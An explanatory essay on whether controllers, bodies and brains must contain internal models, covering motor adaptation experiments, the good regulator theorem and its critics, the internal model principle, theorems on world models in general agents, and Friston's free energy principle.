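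Li shows that three different minimal circuits can implement any controller of this complexity. The circuits send the muscle identical commands, but their neurons fire in very different ways. A neuroscientist could therefore record from one of these circuits without finding any neuron whose activity looked like a prediction. Nor could they tell which circuit the arm had from its behaviour, just as they could not tell an imitation eye from a plain integrator by watching eye movements.

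### Learning to reach in a force field

Learned movements might seem better evidence of a model, because the nervous system has to acquire something new. In 1994 Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi asked people to reach for targets while holding a robot's handle. The robot pushed on the hand with a force that depended on the hand's velocity, an arrangement called a force field. At first the reaches curved, but with practice they became nearly straight again. When the robot stopped pushing, the reaches curved the opposite way. Kurtzer takes such after-effects to show that the brain has updated its representation of the arm's dynamics.

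After-effects do show that people had not simply stiffened their arms. Suppose the robot pushes the hand to the right with 6 newtons, and the arm resists sideways displacement with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre. If we ignore the arm's inertia, the errors are:

| What the person does | Error with the force | Error when the force is removed |
|---|---|---|
| nothing new | 3 cm right | 0 |
| doubles the arm's stiffness | 1.5 cm right | 0 |
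| pushes left with 6 newtons | 0 | 3 cm left |

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi also found after-effects in a part of the workspace where people had not practised with the force. The pattern suggested that people had learned forces relative to their joints, not to the room. This counts against the idea that they had memorised a separate series of pushes for each reach. But not every mechanism that could produce the push to the left involves calculating the force.

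### Feldman's thresholds

Anatol Feldman has argued since the 1960s that the brain does not calculate muscle forces at all. In his account, each muscle has a threshold length beyond which it becomes active:

activation = length − threshold + a multiple of the muscle's stretching velocity,

or zero if this is negative. The brain moves the arm by changing the thresholds. The arm then goes to the position where the muscles' forces balance each other and any load.

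Feldman's account can explain adaptation without a model of the load. In the example above, the hand ends up 3 centimetres to the right of the position that the thresholds specify. For the next reach, the brain can shift that position 3 centimetres to the left. It only has to know the error, not the force or the arm's stiffness. When the force disappears, the hand goes 3 centimetres too far left, so Feldman's account also predicts the after-effect. A computer simulation based on his idea used such a correction, a simple linear one, and closely matched data on how people adapt to loads without calculating inverse dynamics.

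James Lackner and Paul DiZio published an experiment in 1994 that is harder to explain. They asked people to reach for targets in a slowly rotating room. The rotation pushes a moving hand sideways, but the push vanishes when the hand stops. At first, people missed the targets. If the thresholds determine where the hand comes to rest, it should have reached the target, perhaps by a curved path. Feldman and his colleagues replied that the disturbance may have led people to change their thresholds during the reach. That is possible, but the account becomes difficult to test if the thresholds can change whenever the hand ends up in the wrong place.

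The correction also becomes more complicated when the force depends on velocity. A fast reach needs a larger shift than a slow one, and a reach in another direction needs a different shift. Whatever stores these shifts has to reflect how the force varies with speed and direction, even if it never computes a force.

### Changing the policy directly

Alkis Hadjiosif, John Krakauer and Adrian Haith proposed another alternative in 2021, in which errors directly adjust the brain's policy, its rule for turning a goal and the current situation into a command. If the hand went too far right, the brain would change the next command to send it further left, without using a prediction. In the usual account, the brain first uses the error to correct its forward model, then uses the model to choose a better command.

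Both kinds of learning produce after-effects, so the three researchers looked for a case in which they differ. They mirrored people's view of their hand movements, swapping left and right. If the hand goes 1 centimetre too far right, the person now sees an error to the left. A policy that corrects a fifth of the visible error then sends the hand 1.2 centimetres too far right on the next reach and 1.44 on the one after. With an accurate forward model of the mirror, the brain could instead correct the next reach to the left.

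In three experiments with 47 people, a mirrored view of the hand caused the unconscious part of adaptation to make errors grow. Direct policy learning can explain this, because a policy that learns directly from errors needs the correct sign, which the mirrored view reverses. The sign is also all that the simple rule needs to adapt the eye reflex to reversing prisms. A forward model that was still inaccurate could also have increased errors at first, but direct policy learning better fitted how adaptation developed over time and varied between targets.

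These experiments changed what people saw, not the forces on their arms, so extending the result to force fields is reasonable but not certain. Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith accept that the brain uses forward models to keep track of the body. They doubt only that it uses them to plan movements after adaptation.

Adjusting an existing set of reflexes can work well even for walking. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion*, simulated a person with 18 leg muscles. Reflexes with a fixed arrangement activate each muscle in response to delayed signals of muscle length, speed and force. A learned policy adjusts only four of the reflexes' gains and thresholds, based on the body's current state. Without further training, the simulated person could also walk with weakened muscles and cope with pushes.

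After-effects are therefore good evidence that the brain stores an adjustment suited to a particular force field. This adjustment resembles the cruise control's slope rule, whose value of 7.4 was right for only one car. It may be part of an inverse model, but after-effects do not show that the brain predicts the result of a command, let alone that it can rehearse a movement offline.

### When stiffening is better than feedback

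Stiffening cannot explain after-effects, but it helps when people cannot predict the direction of a disturbance. Berret and Jean calculated the best mix of stiffness and feedback for balancing a forearm upright for five seconds with a 2.3 kg load at the hand. If the muscles are relaxed, the arm falls, and its lean grows by a factor of 2.7 about every 0.19 seconds.

Gravity pulls the forearm over with a torque of 10.75 newton metres per radian, and the relaxed joint supplies 1 in the other direction. According to the muscle equation at the start of this section, the arm stays upright without feedback if

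20 × (a + b) + 1 > 10.75, so a + b > 0.49.

Activating each muscle at about a quarter of its maximum is therefore enough. Berret and Jean weighed effort against accuracy by adding the squares of the activations to a penalty for errors. By that measure, this much tension counts as much as letting the arm stay about 6 degrees off target. Feedback is the better choice if it can keep the errors small with less effort.

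The best mix of muscle stiffness and feedback depends on how noisy the senses are. With a fifth of the normal sensory noise, the best strategy relied mostly on feedback and tensed the muscles only slightly. With normal noise, it tensed them moderately but still relied mostly on feedback. With five times the normal noise, it relied almost entirely on stiffness. Longer delays also favoured stiffness over feedback.

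An arm sometimes needs both stiffness and feedback. Berret and Jean also simulated reaching in an unstable force field, which pushed the hand off course with 3 newtons more force for every centimetre it strayed. The best strategy was to stiffen the arm, especially when the person could not see. The field also made stronger feedback best when vision was available, but weaker feedback best when it was not. These trends agree with experiments on people, but the amounts are less reliable because Berret and Jean had to make the simulated muscles ten times stiffer than in an earlier model to resist the field.

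A stiff arm resists a push even if nothing predicts the push, but in these simulations a computer used the equations of the arm to choose the stiffness. The feedback also relied on a state estimator with a forward model. The study therefore shows when stiffening is worthwhile, but doesn't explain how a brain discovers this. People might find a suitable stiffness by trial and error, tensing more after large errors and relaxing after small ones.

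### Where mechanics is no longer enough

Preflexes depend on conditions that are not always present. When the cannon fired in the second half of a step, none of Jindrich and Full's cockroaches recovered before the step ended. On smooth surfaces, where their feet had little grip, cockroaches did not recover within a step even when the cannon fired earlier in it. At Georgia Tech, obstacles taller than three times hip height did change the cockroaches' muscle activity.

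A lasting force leaves even a very stiff limb with a steady error, like that of the proportionally controlled car on the hill. To bring the hand back to the target, the nervous system has to change its commands to the muscles.

A muscle's mechanical response to a given stretch is also the same whatever caused the stretch. If the floor slides backwards under someone's feet, the body leans forwards and the calf muscles stretch. They stretch in a similar way if the floor tilts so that the toes rise. Pulling harder with the calves helps on the sliding floor, but on the tilting floor it pushes the body over backwards. Springy ankles and a purely local stretch reflex would pull in both cases. Kurtzer cites experiments in which the ankle muscles' long-latency responses differed between the two, which requires information from beyond the stretched muscle.

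## Theorems said to prove that a regulator must contain a model

Governors, passive walkers and springy legs all seem to regulate without a model. Some theorems appear to rule this out, but they prove less than some researchers who cite them suggest, and what they prove depends on their assumptions. Conant and Ashby wrote that, given their 1970 theorem, there was no longer any question "whether the brain models its environment: it must". Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* lists psychologists, roboticists and neuroscientists, including Michael Graziano, who cite this theorem or a related one in support of internal models.

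### A room, three kinds of weather and the best policy

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in some state S, which varies at random. A regulator takes an action R, and the state and the action together determine an outcome Z. A successful regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −(sum over all outcomes of p × log₂ p),

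where p is the probability of each outcome. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely. It works even for outcomes that one can only classify, such as the species of fish in a net. However, it ignores whether the outcome is a good one. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 °F (177 °C), which would have a nearly perfect score.

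Suppose a room has a heater and a window, and the weather is frosty, cloudy or sunny, each on a third of days. The room then reaches these temperatures:

| Action | Frosty | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| run the heater | 20 °C | 25 °C | 30 °C |
| do nothing | 15 °C | 20 °C | 25 °C |
| open the window | 10 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |

One regulator runs the heater in frost and does nothing under cloud. In sunshine it opens the window at random, half the time. The room is at 20 °C on five days in six and at 25 °C on the rest, so the entropy of its temperature is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always opened the window in sunshine, the room would always be at 20 °C and the entropy would be zero.

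The proof generalises this improvement. Suppose that in some state the best possible regulator sometimes produces outcome a and sometimes outcome b, and that a is at least as likely as b overall. Now let it choose the action that leads to a slightly more often in that state, which moves a probability of δ from b to a. As δ grows, the entropy changes at the rate

log₂ ((p(b) − δ) / (p(a) + δ)),

which is negative. The new regulator would therefore be better than the best one, which is impossible. So the best regulator always produces a single outcome in any given state.

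More than one action may lead to that outcome. On a cloudy day the room is at 20 °C whether the window is open or shut, so the regulator could toss a coin without raising the entropy. Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. The simplest of the best regulators take exactly one action in each state, so that

R = h(S)

for some mapping h. In the example, h could be "heater, nothing, window" or "heater, window, window". Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states seen through a mapping. If no policy can make every outcome the same, the best mapping may depend on how common each state is. They concluded that a regulator needs a changing model if these frequencies change.

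### What the good regulator theorem leaves out

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper refers to every good regulator, but the theorem covers only the simplest of the best ones. They acknowledged this and dismissed the others as unnecessarily complex. Thobani doubts that a regulator without random choices is always simpler, since building one whose actions contain no noise may take extra work.

The mapping can also discard all information about the system. If the climate in the example had no frost, a window fixed open would keep the room at 20 °C in any weather. A constant action is still mathematically a function of the weather, so the open window would count as a model of it. Thobani makes the same point with a golf putter held at a fixed angle, on ground sloped so that every ball rolls into the hole. Such a mapping doesn't distinguish good regulators from bad ones either, because the position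 of a jammed throttle is also a function of the slope of the road.

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called Conant and Ashby's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He objected that Conant and Ashby introduce a regulator that receives information about disturbances, but their proof assumes it knows the system's state perfectly when it chooses its action. Such a regulator does not need to infer the state, and it would count as a model even if it only copied the state to its output.

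The mathematician John Baez tried to reconstruct the argument in a 2016 blog post but could offer only "a guess about the essential core" of it, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of Wentworth's essay. Virgo and colleagues credit both Baez and Wentworth with noticing that the paper doesn't prove the claim in its title.

The theorem also does not cover prediction, because it describes a single choice in a known state and not how the state changes over time. It fits the cruise control's slope rule better than an ordinary thermostat, which measures the room's temperature and not the weather. For the eye reflex, the theorem implies that the best simple reflex turns the eyes at a speed that depends only on how the head is turning. This is true, but it does not help decide whether the brainstem contains an inverse model of the eye.

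### Storing information before the task is known

Wentworth first repaired the theorem by giving the regulator data about the system instead of direct access to its state. He also replaced the goal of low entropy with that of maximizing expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The data determine a posterior distribution, the probability of each possible state given those data. If two sets of data lead to the same posterior, the same choice is best for both, so the simplest of the best regulators base their choices only on the posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* discusses this version and allows the outcomes to be partly random.

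This shows only that the regulator behaves like one that calculates probabilities. A list that pairs each reading with an action would behave the same way. Wentworth therefore looked for conditions under which something inside the regulator must correspond to the probabilities.

Suppose a garden controller takes its readings in the evening, stores a note and discards the readings. Depending on the readings, the chance of frost that night is 10%, 30% or 80%. Later the controller learns which of two jobs it has to do:

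- Covering the plants costs 1 unit, and frost on uncovered plants costs 5. Covering them is worthwhile if the chance of frost is above 20%.
- Draining a pipe costs 1 unit, and a burst pipe costs 2. Draining it is worthwhile if the chance is above 50%.

If the controller only had to protect the plants, it would need two notes, "cover" and "leave". The readings that imply 30% and 80% could share a note. If either job might come up, it needs a different note for each of the three probabilities. With enough possible jobs, each with its own threshold, the note would have to identify the probability exactly. If storage is limited, the note should contain nothing else. If a clear sky and a falling thermometer each imply a 30% chance, they should lead to the same note.

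In general, the stored information then corresponds one-to-one with the posterior distribution over the system's states. Wentworth's result depends on four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible choices, in terms of expected utility.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to keep what it needs from the earlier stage until it acts.
- It stores as little information as it can without making worse choices.
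- The later information can set so many different tasks that, for any two different posteriors, at least one task has a different best strategy.

This is a much better argument for an internal model than the 1970 theorem, because it concerns what the regulator stores. The third condition matters because a regulator with spare memory could keep all its raw readings and work out the probabilities later or never. Even when all four conditions hold, the regulator needs to store only what it knows about the system's state. It might have got that knowledge from a table, and the theorem does not require it to predict the effects of its own actions.

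A reflex with one task fails the fourth condition, because it can store a command, like the note "cover", without storing any probabilities. The brain's estimates of head velocity and gravity are a better candidate, because eye movements, perception and perhaps the control of blood pressure all use them. Such an estimate may be a single number and still identify a whole probability distribution, as it does in a simple Kalman filter once the uncertainty has settled at a constant value. Wentworth's theorem gives a reason to expect such shared estimates, although nobody has shown that the brain meets the theorem's conditions about optimal choices and minimal storage.

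### Why exact regulation needs an integrator

The control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a different result in 1976, known as the internal model principle. To cancel a whole class of disturbances exactly, even when the properties of the system it controls change, a controller must use error feedback and reproduce the dynamics that generate the disturbances. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version that uses only sets and functions.

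In the cruise control example, the car needs 0.52 of extra throttle to hold its speed exactly on the 4-degree hill and half as much on a 2-degree hill, although the error is zero on both. The controller therefore needs an internal quantity that can stay at either value while the error is zero. An integrator, which is the running total in the cruise control, can do this.

The integrator is also a model of a constant disturbance in a precise sense. If d is the disturbance, I the running total, e the error and k a gain, then

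rate of change of d = 0

rate of change of I = k × e.

When the error is zero, both equations have the same form, so the running total stays constant by itself, as the disturbance does. The total can differ from hill to hill because "constant" describes a class of disturbances rather than a particular one.

Other classes of disturbance require other models. Suppose the road rises and dips every 400 metres, with slopes of up to 1 degree, so that a car at 20 m/s meets a new hill every 20 seconds. With a proportional gain of 0.5, the speed swings by 0.23 m/s on either side of the set value. Adding an integral term with a gain of 0.1 per second increases the swings slightly, to 0.25 m/s, although it removes the error entirely on a constant slope. To cancel the swings, the controller needs a part that can produce a 20-second oscillation with no input, because the throttle must keep rising and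 falling even when the error is zero.

This oscillator matches the disturbance from the road, and the controller can achieve this without containing any description of the car (the plant). If the car carried a heavy load, the controller would adjust the size and timing of the oscillation until the error disappeared again. But if the driver raised the set speed to 25 m/s, the hills would come every 16 seconds and the error would return, because the oscillator would have the wrong period.

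The argument depends on the requirement to cope with changes in the plant. The slope rule would hold the speed exactly without an integrator, but only in a car for which 7.4 was the right number. Conant and Ashby complain that feedback acts only after an error has occurred. This is compatible with the principle, which concerns the error that remains after the car's speed has settled.

Approximate regulation does not need such a model. The Watt governor, which has no integrator, lets the engine slow down when the load increases. A standing person who uses feedback only on angle and velocity leans a little further under a constant push. A small steady error like this may be harmless, in which case the principle gives no reason to expect an integrator.

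### Wonham's assumptions and Thobani's bicycle

Wonham divides the whole system into the plant, the controller and an outside world that produces the disturbances or the signals to follow. His theorem assumes that the system always reaches its target and stays there, and that outside signals affect the controller only when there is an error. It also assumes that the controller's behaviour distinguishes between the states of the outside world. He then proves that the controller structurally matches the outside world and that no two states of the world share a controller state. Unlike the open window in Conant and Ashby's theorem, the controller therefore cannot stay constant while the world changes.

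*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that this set-up assumes that neither the controller nor the plant can affect the outside world, that the controller can observe the plant completely, and that the system must reach its target from every starting state. An animal chasing prey violates the first assumption, because the prey reacts. Virgo and colleagues avoid these assumptions by defining a model in terms of beliefs that an observer attributes to the system.

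Thobani argues that the definition of a model is still too broad. He imagines a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over ground whose height changes by half as much at each step until the ground is flat. The spring's length always corresponds to the ground's height. Once the ground is flat, the bicycle is level and there is no error, so Thobani concludes that Wonham's conditions hold. But nobody could use the spring to predict how the ground will change, because its length carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it.

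The cruise control's integrator does not have this weakness. If the speed sensor froze at 20 m/s, the running total would keep supplying 0.52 of throttle, which would be correct until the hill ended. One could exclude the spring by requiring the controller to keep matching the world even while the world does not affect it.

Thobani replies with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The rock contains a natural clock, such as radioactive decay, and the first wave throws it up the beach or drags it out to sea. The time on the clock and the place where the rock landed together determine the height of every later wave, so one can sort the rock's states into two groups that alternate exactly as the waves do. But nothing uses these groups, and unless the states in each group have something else in common, one would have to know the waves to sort them. Thobani concludes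 that a genuine model must make predictions that a controller or person can use.

His rock is a good objection to the formal definition, but it does not discredit the integrator. The throttle depends directly on the running total, which is proportional to the load on the car. The integrator's only "prediction" is that this load will stay the same, so an engineer can reasonably say it predicts nothing.

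### Moving targets and swimming bacteria

Broucke bases her theory of the cerebellum on the internal model principle. She proposes that the cerebellum's main function is to cancel disturbances and follow signals that come from outside the body, using models of those signals that it adjusts through experience.

In *On the Use of Regulator Theory in Neuroscience with Implications for Robotics*, Broucke applies this idea to monkeys following a moving target with their eyes. In one kind of experiment, the monkey first follows a target moving at constant speed. The apparatus then keeps the target's image at the centre of the monkey's gaze, whatever the eyes do, so the error is zero. The eyes still keep moving for some time. They also keep moving when the target briefly disappears, and some Purkinje cells in the cerebellum remain active while it is hidden.

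A controller driven only by the present error would stop in both cases. In Broucke's model, the cerebellum receives a copy of its own output through a return pathway, and this loop can sustain the movement when the error is zero. The results are therefore what one would expect if the brain modelled the target's motion. But other circuits that store the eyes' recent speed could produce similar results. Also, in Broucke's simulation, the eye did not stay reliably on target while the error signal was fixed at zero.

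A hidden target also poses a problem for the model, because having no error signal is different from having an error of zero. If the loop always kept running, the eyes would keep tracking a target that had gone for good. Broucke offers the plausible hypothesis that a higher brain centre switches the loop off when the animal loses interest.

Her model contains a model of the plant. Its brainstem integrator follows the same equation as the eye and estimates where the eye is pointing, much like the imitation eye described earlier for the reflex. Finding an integrator in the brain therefore does not by itself show what that integrator models, since this one adds up commands and the one in the cruise control adds up errors.

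The fast eye reflex falls outside the internal model principle because it has no immediate error feedback. Its slow learning fits the principle better, at least under the simple rule described earlier, because the gain stops changing once the retinal slip is zero. Under that rule, the gain is a kind of running total and can cancel a constant mismatch, such as the one produced by magnifying lenses.

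Broucke also mentions an application to bacteria, in which Tau-Mu Yi, John Doyle and colleagues used the principle in 2000 to analyse chemotaxis, the way bacteria find food. A swimming *E. coli* alternates between straight runs and tumbles that point it in a new direction. Attractive chemicals make its receptors less active, which makes it tumble less. The cell then slowly adds methyl groups to the receptors, which restores their activity. A simplified version is

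activity = m − c

rate of change of m = k × (A − activity),

where c is the effect of the chemical, m the effect of the methyl groups and A the normal level of activity. If c jumps to a new constant value, the activity drops and then returns exactly to A. The methyl groups act as an integrator, and so as a model of a constant concentration.

A cell that swims towards food meets a rising concentration instead. If c increases at a steady rate g, the activity settles at A − g / k. This is below normal, so the cell keeps tumbling less and continues in the right direction. The bacterium benefits from the model it has, but an additional model of steadily rising concentrations would cancel this drop in activity, which signals that the cell is heading towards food.

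### Agents that can pursue many goals

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, answer him with a theorem about agents that can pursue many different goals. They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each possible next state is, given the current state and the action taken.

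Their agent receives a goal and chooses its actions according to the goal and what has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that an outsider can then work out each transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

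√(2 P (1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The outsider learns the probabilities by offering the agent pairs of incompatible goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent can succeed either by opening the door at most k times in 100 pulls or by opening it more than k times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. A good agent will aim for more than k if k is 50 and for at most k if k is 90. Its choice changes when k is near 70, so the outsider can infer that the probability is about 70%.

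If an event has a probability of 50%, the behavior of an agent that does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps determines that probability to within 10 percentage points. Reducing the error to 1 point requires goals of 5,001 steps. If the agent has only half the best possible success rate, an error of 10 points requires goals of 101 steps. Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that did not meet the theorem's standard for every goal. The average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal length in steps, as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

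The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules do not change, and that the agent can see the environment's state and get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random. It also shows that even less general agents contain enough information to reconstruct the environment.

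The agent "contains" a model in the sense that someone who knew all its choices could calculate the probabilities. An enormous table of goals and actions would qualify, even though no part of it makes a prediction. The theorem therefore does not show that an agent has a predictive component that an experimenter could damage, or that it can run a model offline. It does show that a widely capable agent must learn how its world works, because it would fail at some of its goals if its choices reflected badly wrong probabilities.

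By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, its policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, even if it always makes the best choice. If one lever opens a door with a probability of 70% and another with a probability of 60%, the best choice is the first lever, and it would still be the first lever if the probabilities were 90% and 10%.

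A stretch reflex or a thermostat reveals even less, because it has a single built-in goal. Standing takes longer but is also one goal, so the theorem does not show that a person who balances well must have a model of a falling body. Reaching is closer to the ability the theorem describes, because people can touch almost any sequence of targets. Even if errors adjust the brain's reaching policy directly, as Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith proposed, the theorem suggests that the policy could still come to encode how the arm behaves, provided it worked for a wide enough range of long sequences.

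## Reading beliefs into any system that regulates

The 2025 theorem by Virgo and colleagues applies to every good regulator, including thermostats, doorstops and living bodies. It uses the attributed-belief sense of "model" from the first section and also requires the beliefs to change consistently as information arrives.

### Agents, rooms and regulating sets

Virgo and colleagues treat an agent and its environment as two coupled machines that change in steps. At each step, the agent's state determines its action. The action and the environment's state then determine the environment's next state and a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state. The agent need not be a computer, since this is only a way of describing how two things affect each other.

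A simple thermostat illustrates the other definitions. It has two states, on and off. In each step the room warms by 1 degree if the heater is on and cools by 1 degree if it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 20 °C or below, "medium" at 21 or 22 °C, and "warm" at 23 °C or above. A cold reading turns the thermostat on, a warm reading turns it off, and a medium reading leaves it as it was.

The observer picks a good set, which consists of the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. For a room, Virgo and colleagues suggest any temperature from 19 to 25 °C. A system that starts in the good set may not stay there. If the room is at 19 °C and the thermostat happens to be off, the next temperature is 18 °C. They therefore define a regulating set as a non-empty collection of combinations, all within the good set, that the system never leaves once it is in one of them.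 The thermostat's normal cycle is a regulating set:

on at 20 → on at 21 → on at 22 → off at 23 → off at 22 → off at 21 → on at 20

An agent is a good regulator if it has at least one regulating set. This definition is lenient because regulation only has to work from some starting points.

### From a regulating set to beliefs

To find the beliefs, the observer lists the environment states that occur with each agent state in the regulating set. The thermostat "believes" that the room is at 20, 21 or 22 °C when it is on, and at 21, 22 or 23 °C when it is off. These beliefs specify which states are possible, but not how probable each one is.

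The beliefs must also change in a consistent way. Imagine a person who starts with the same list of possible temperatures, understands how the room behaves, and knows the latest action and sensor reading. That person can work out which temperatures are possible now. The belief that goes with the thermostat's next state must include all of them:

| State and belief | Possible after one step | Reading | What a person could conclude | Next state and belief |
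|---|---|---|---|---|
| on: 20, 21 or 22 °C | 21, 22 or 23 °C | medium | 21 or 22 °C | on: 20, 21 or 22 °C |
| on: 20, 21 or 22 °C | 21, 22 or 23 °C | warm | 23 °C | off: 21, 22 or 23 °C |
| off: 21, 22 or 23 °C | 20, 21 or 22 °C | medium | 21 or 22 °C | off: 21, 22 or 23 °C |
| off: 21, 22 or 23 °C | 20, 21 or 22 °C | cold | 20 °C | on: 20, 21 or 22 °C |

The new belief may include extra possibilities, because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget. After a warm reading, a person would know the room is at exactly 23 °C. The thermostat cannot retain this, because it is in the same off state at 23 °C as at 21 °C.

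The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that meet three conditions. The beliefs must be consistent, at least one agent state must have a belief that allows some possibility, and no belief may allow an environment state in which the agent would be failing.

The proof takes a few lines because each condition on the beliefs restates a condition on the regulating set. The system never leaves the set, so if the set contains the pair of 22 °C and "on", it also contains the pair of the next temperature and the thermostat's next state. The consistency condition is the same requirement, applied to beliefs. The set is non-empty exactly when some belief allows a possibility, and it lies within the good set exactly when every belief guarantees success. Virgo and colleagues describe the beliefs and goals as the two sets "in disguise". An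 observer can therefore find the beliefs by watching how the thermostat and the room behave together, without looking inside the thermostat.

The beliefs can be false. Suppose someone opens a window on a freezing day and the room cools to 15 °C with the heater running. The thermostat stays on, and on this interpretation it still believes the room is at 20 to 22 °C. A person with that belief would be surprised by a cold reading straight after heating. But the consistency condition requires nothing after a reading that the beliefs rule out, and the thermostat has no third state to record the conflict.

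### A doorstop and a detective

Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop as an example of a trivial model. It has only one state and therefore only one belief, which is that the door is in a position from which it will stay open, and so will be in such a position at the next step too. The theorem permits this interpretation, but they see little reason to take it seriously.

They contrast the doorstop with a detective who looks for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. Suppose the butler, the cook or the gardener could be guilty, and success means accusing the right person. Accusing the butler is in the good set only if the butler did it. If the regulating set includes a case for each suspect's guilt, the detective has to end up in a different state in each case, and the belief that goes with each accusation has to exclude the other two suspects. A detective who accuses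 the butler whatever the evidence counts as a good regulator only with a regulating set in which the butler is always guilty.

Conant and Ashby concluded that the way to design a regulator is to build a model first. Virgo and colleagues reject this because the designer of a doorstop doesn't need to give it beliefs.

They also accept that the interpretation depends on the observer, who chooses what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it does it. For example, the thermostat's largest regulating set includes every starting point from which the room stays between 19 and 25 °C. If the observer uses that set, the thermostat believes that the room is at 19 to 24 °C when it is on and 20 to 25 °C when it is off. This interpretation of the same thermostat is as valid as the earlier one.

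The observer could even treat the room as the agent, with only small changes to the definitions. In the normal cycle, a room at 20 °C would then believe that the thermostat is on, and a room at 23 °C that it is off. These beliefs are more precise than any the thermostat has about the room.

Virgo and colleagues do not regard the choices as arbitrary. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defends treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals and argues that the patterns that make this possible are real. They also suggest that biology might favour some choices. For an organism, the good set could be the states in which it still exists. The theorem would then apply to an animal that regulates its own body, and the animal's beliefs would still be about its surroundings.

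### Friston's claim that organisms are models

The neuroscientist Karl Friston makes a similar claim in his free energy principle. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) starts with a boundary called a Markov blanket, a set of states that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside. Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. In a cell, the blanket consists of the membrane's surface, through which the outside affects the cell, and the protein filaments beneath it, through which the cell affects the outside. A candle flame has no Markov blanket, because the flow of gas from its surface destroys any pattern almost instantly.

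Friston argues that if a system has a Markov blanket and settles into a stable long-run pattern of behaviour, its internal states will appear to infer what is outside. They will appear to minimise

free energy = surprise + mismatch.

Surprise is −ln p, where p is the long-run probability of the system's state. A state the system occupies half the time has a surprise of 0.7, and one it occupies 1% of the time has a surprise of 4.6. The mismatch measures how far the beliefs encoded by the internal states differ from the beliefs that follow from probability theory. Free energy is surprise plus this mismatch, which is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.

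These beliefs come from a generative model, which gives the probability of every combination of external states and the system's own states. *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* identifies this model with the long-run pattern of behaviour. The thermostat's cycle roughly illustrates this, although it lacks the random disturbances in Friston's theory. Each of its six combinations occurs a sixth of the time, so when the thermostat is on, 20, 21 and 22 °C each have a probability of one third. These are the same beliefs as before with probabilities added. Virgo and colleagues notice the resemblance between the two theories but do not know whether they are exactly related.

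Proponents state the claim with varying strength. Friston writes that systems "will appear to" model their world. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) says that every self-regulating system must "in some sense" embody a generative model. According to *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020), people often take the principle to mean that living systems "just are" generative models of their environment.

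Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that mathematics alone cannot justify the stronger claims. They distinguish the inferences a scientist makes about an organism, using a model, from inferences the organism makes. A Markov blanket was originally a tool for the scientist. In one of their examples, a burglar or a cat may cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge may set off the alarm. The Markov blanket of the movement consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge, but these do not form a physical boundary around anything. Treating a blanket as the real edge of an organism that makes inferences requires further philosophical premises. A commentary on their paper, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

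### The Watt governor as a maker of predictions

The Watt governor, van Gelder's example of regulation without representation, also fits Friston's theory. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, describe it as an agent that observes the angle of its own arms and acts to make the angle match its prediction. They give it this generative model:

observed angle = x + noise

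rate of change of x = −α (x − θ₀) + noise

Here x is a hidden state of the engine, θ₀ is the angle at which the arms settle under the current load, and α is how quickly x returns to that angle. The governor's action and its estimate of x both change to reduce free energy, which in this case depends on squared prediction errors.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg then assume that α is very large, so the estimate goes to θ₀ almost at once and stays there. The action follows

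rate of change of action = −sin θ₀ × P × (θ − θ₀),

where θ is the observed angle and P is the precision of the observation, or how much the governor "trusts" it. If P equals k / I, where I is the inertia of the engine's flywheel and k is a constant linking the arms to the engine's torque, this becomes the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes near its settled value.

The match is exact, but only because they chose the terms to produce it. According to the formula for P, doubling the flywheel's inertia halves the governor's trust in its observations, even if its arms are unchanged. If an extra loom lowers the angle at which the arms settle from 60 to 55 degrees, the predicted angle must also change to 55 degrees, but nothing in the governor has that value until the arms get there. Weinberger made much the same point about the "desired speed" in the textbook equations.

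Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg call it a category mistake to look for a generative model inside the governor, because the noise terms and the value of α belong to the observer's description. They compare the mistake to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron and then applies the right force. They also note that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

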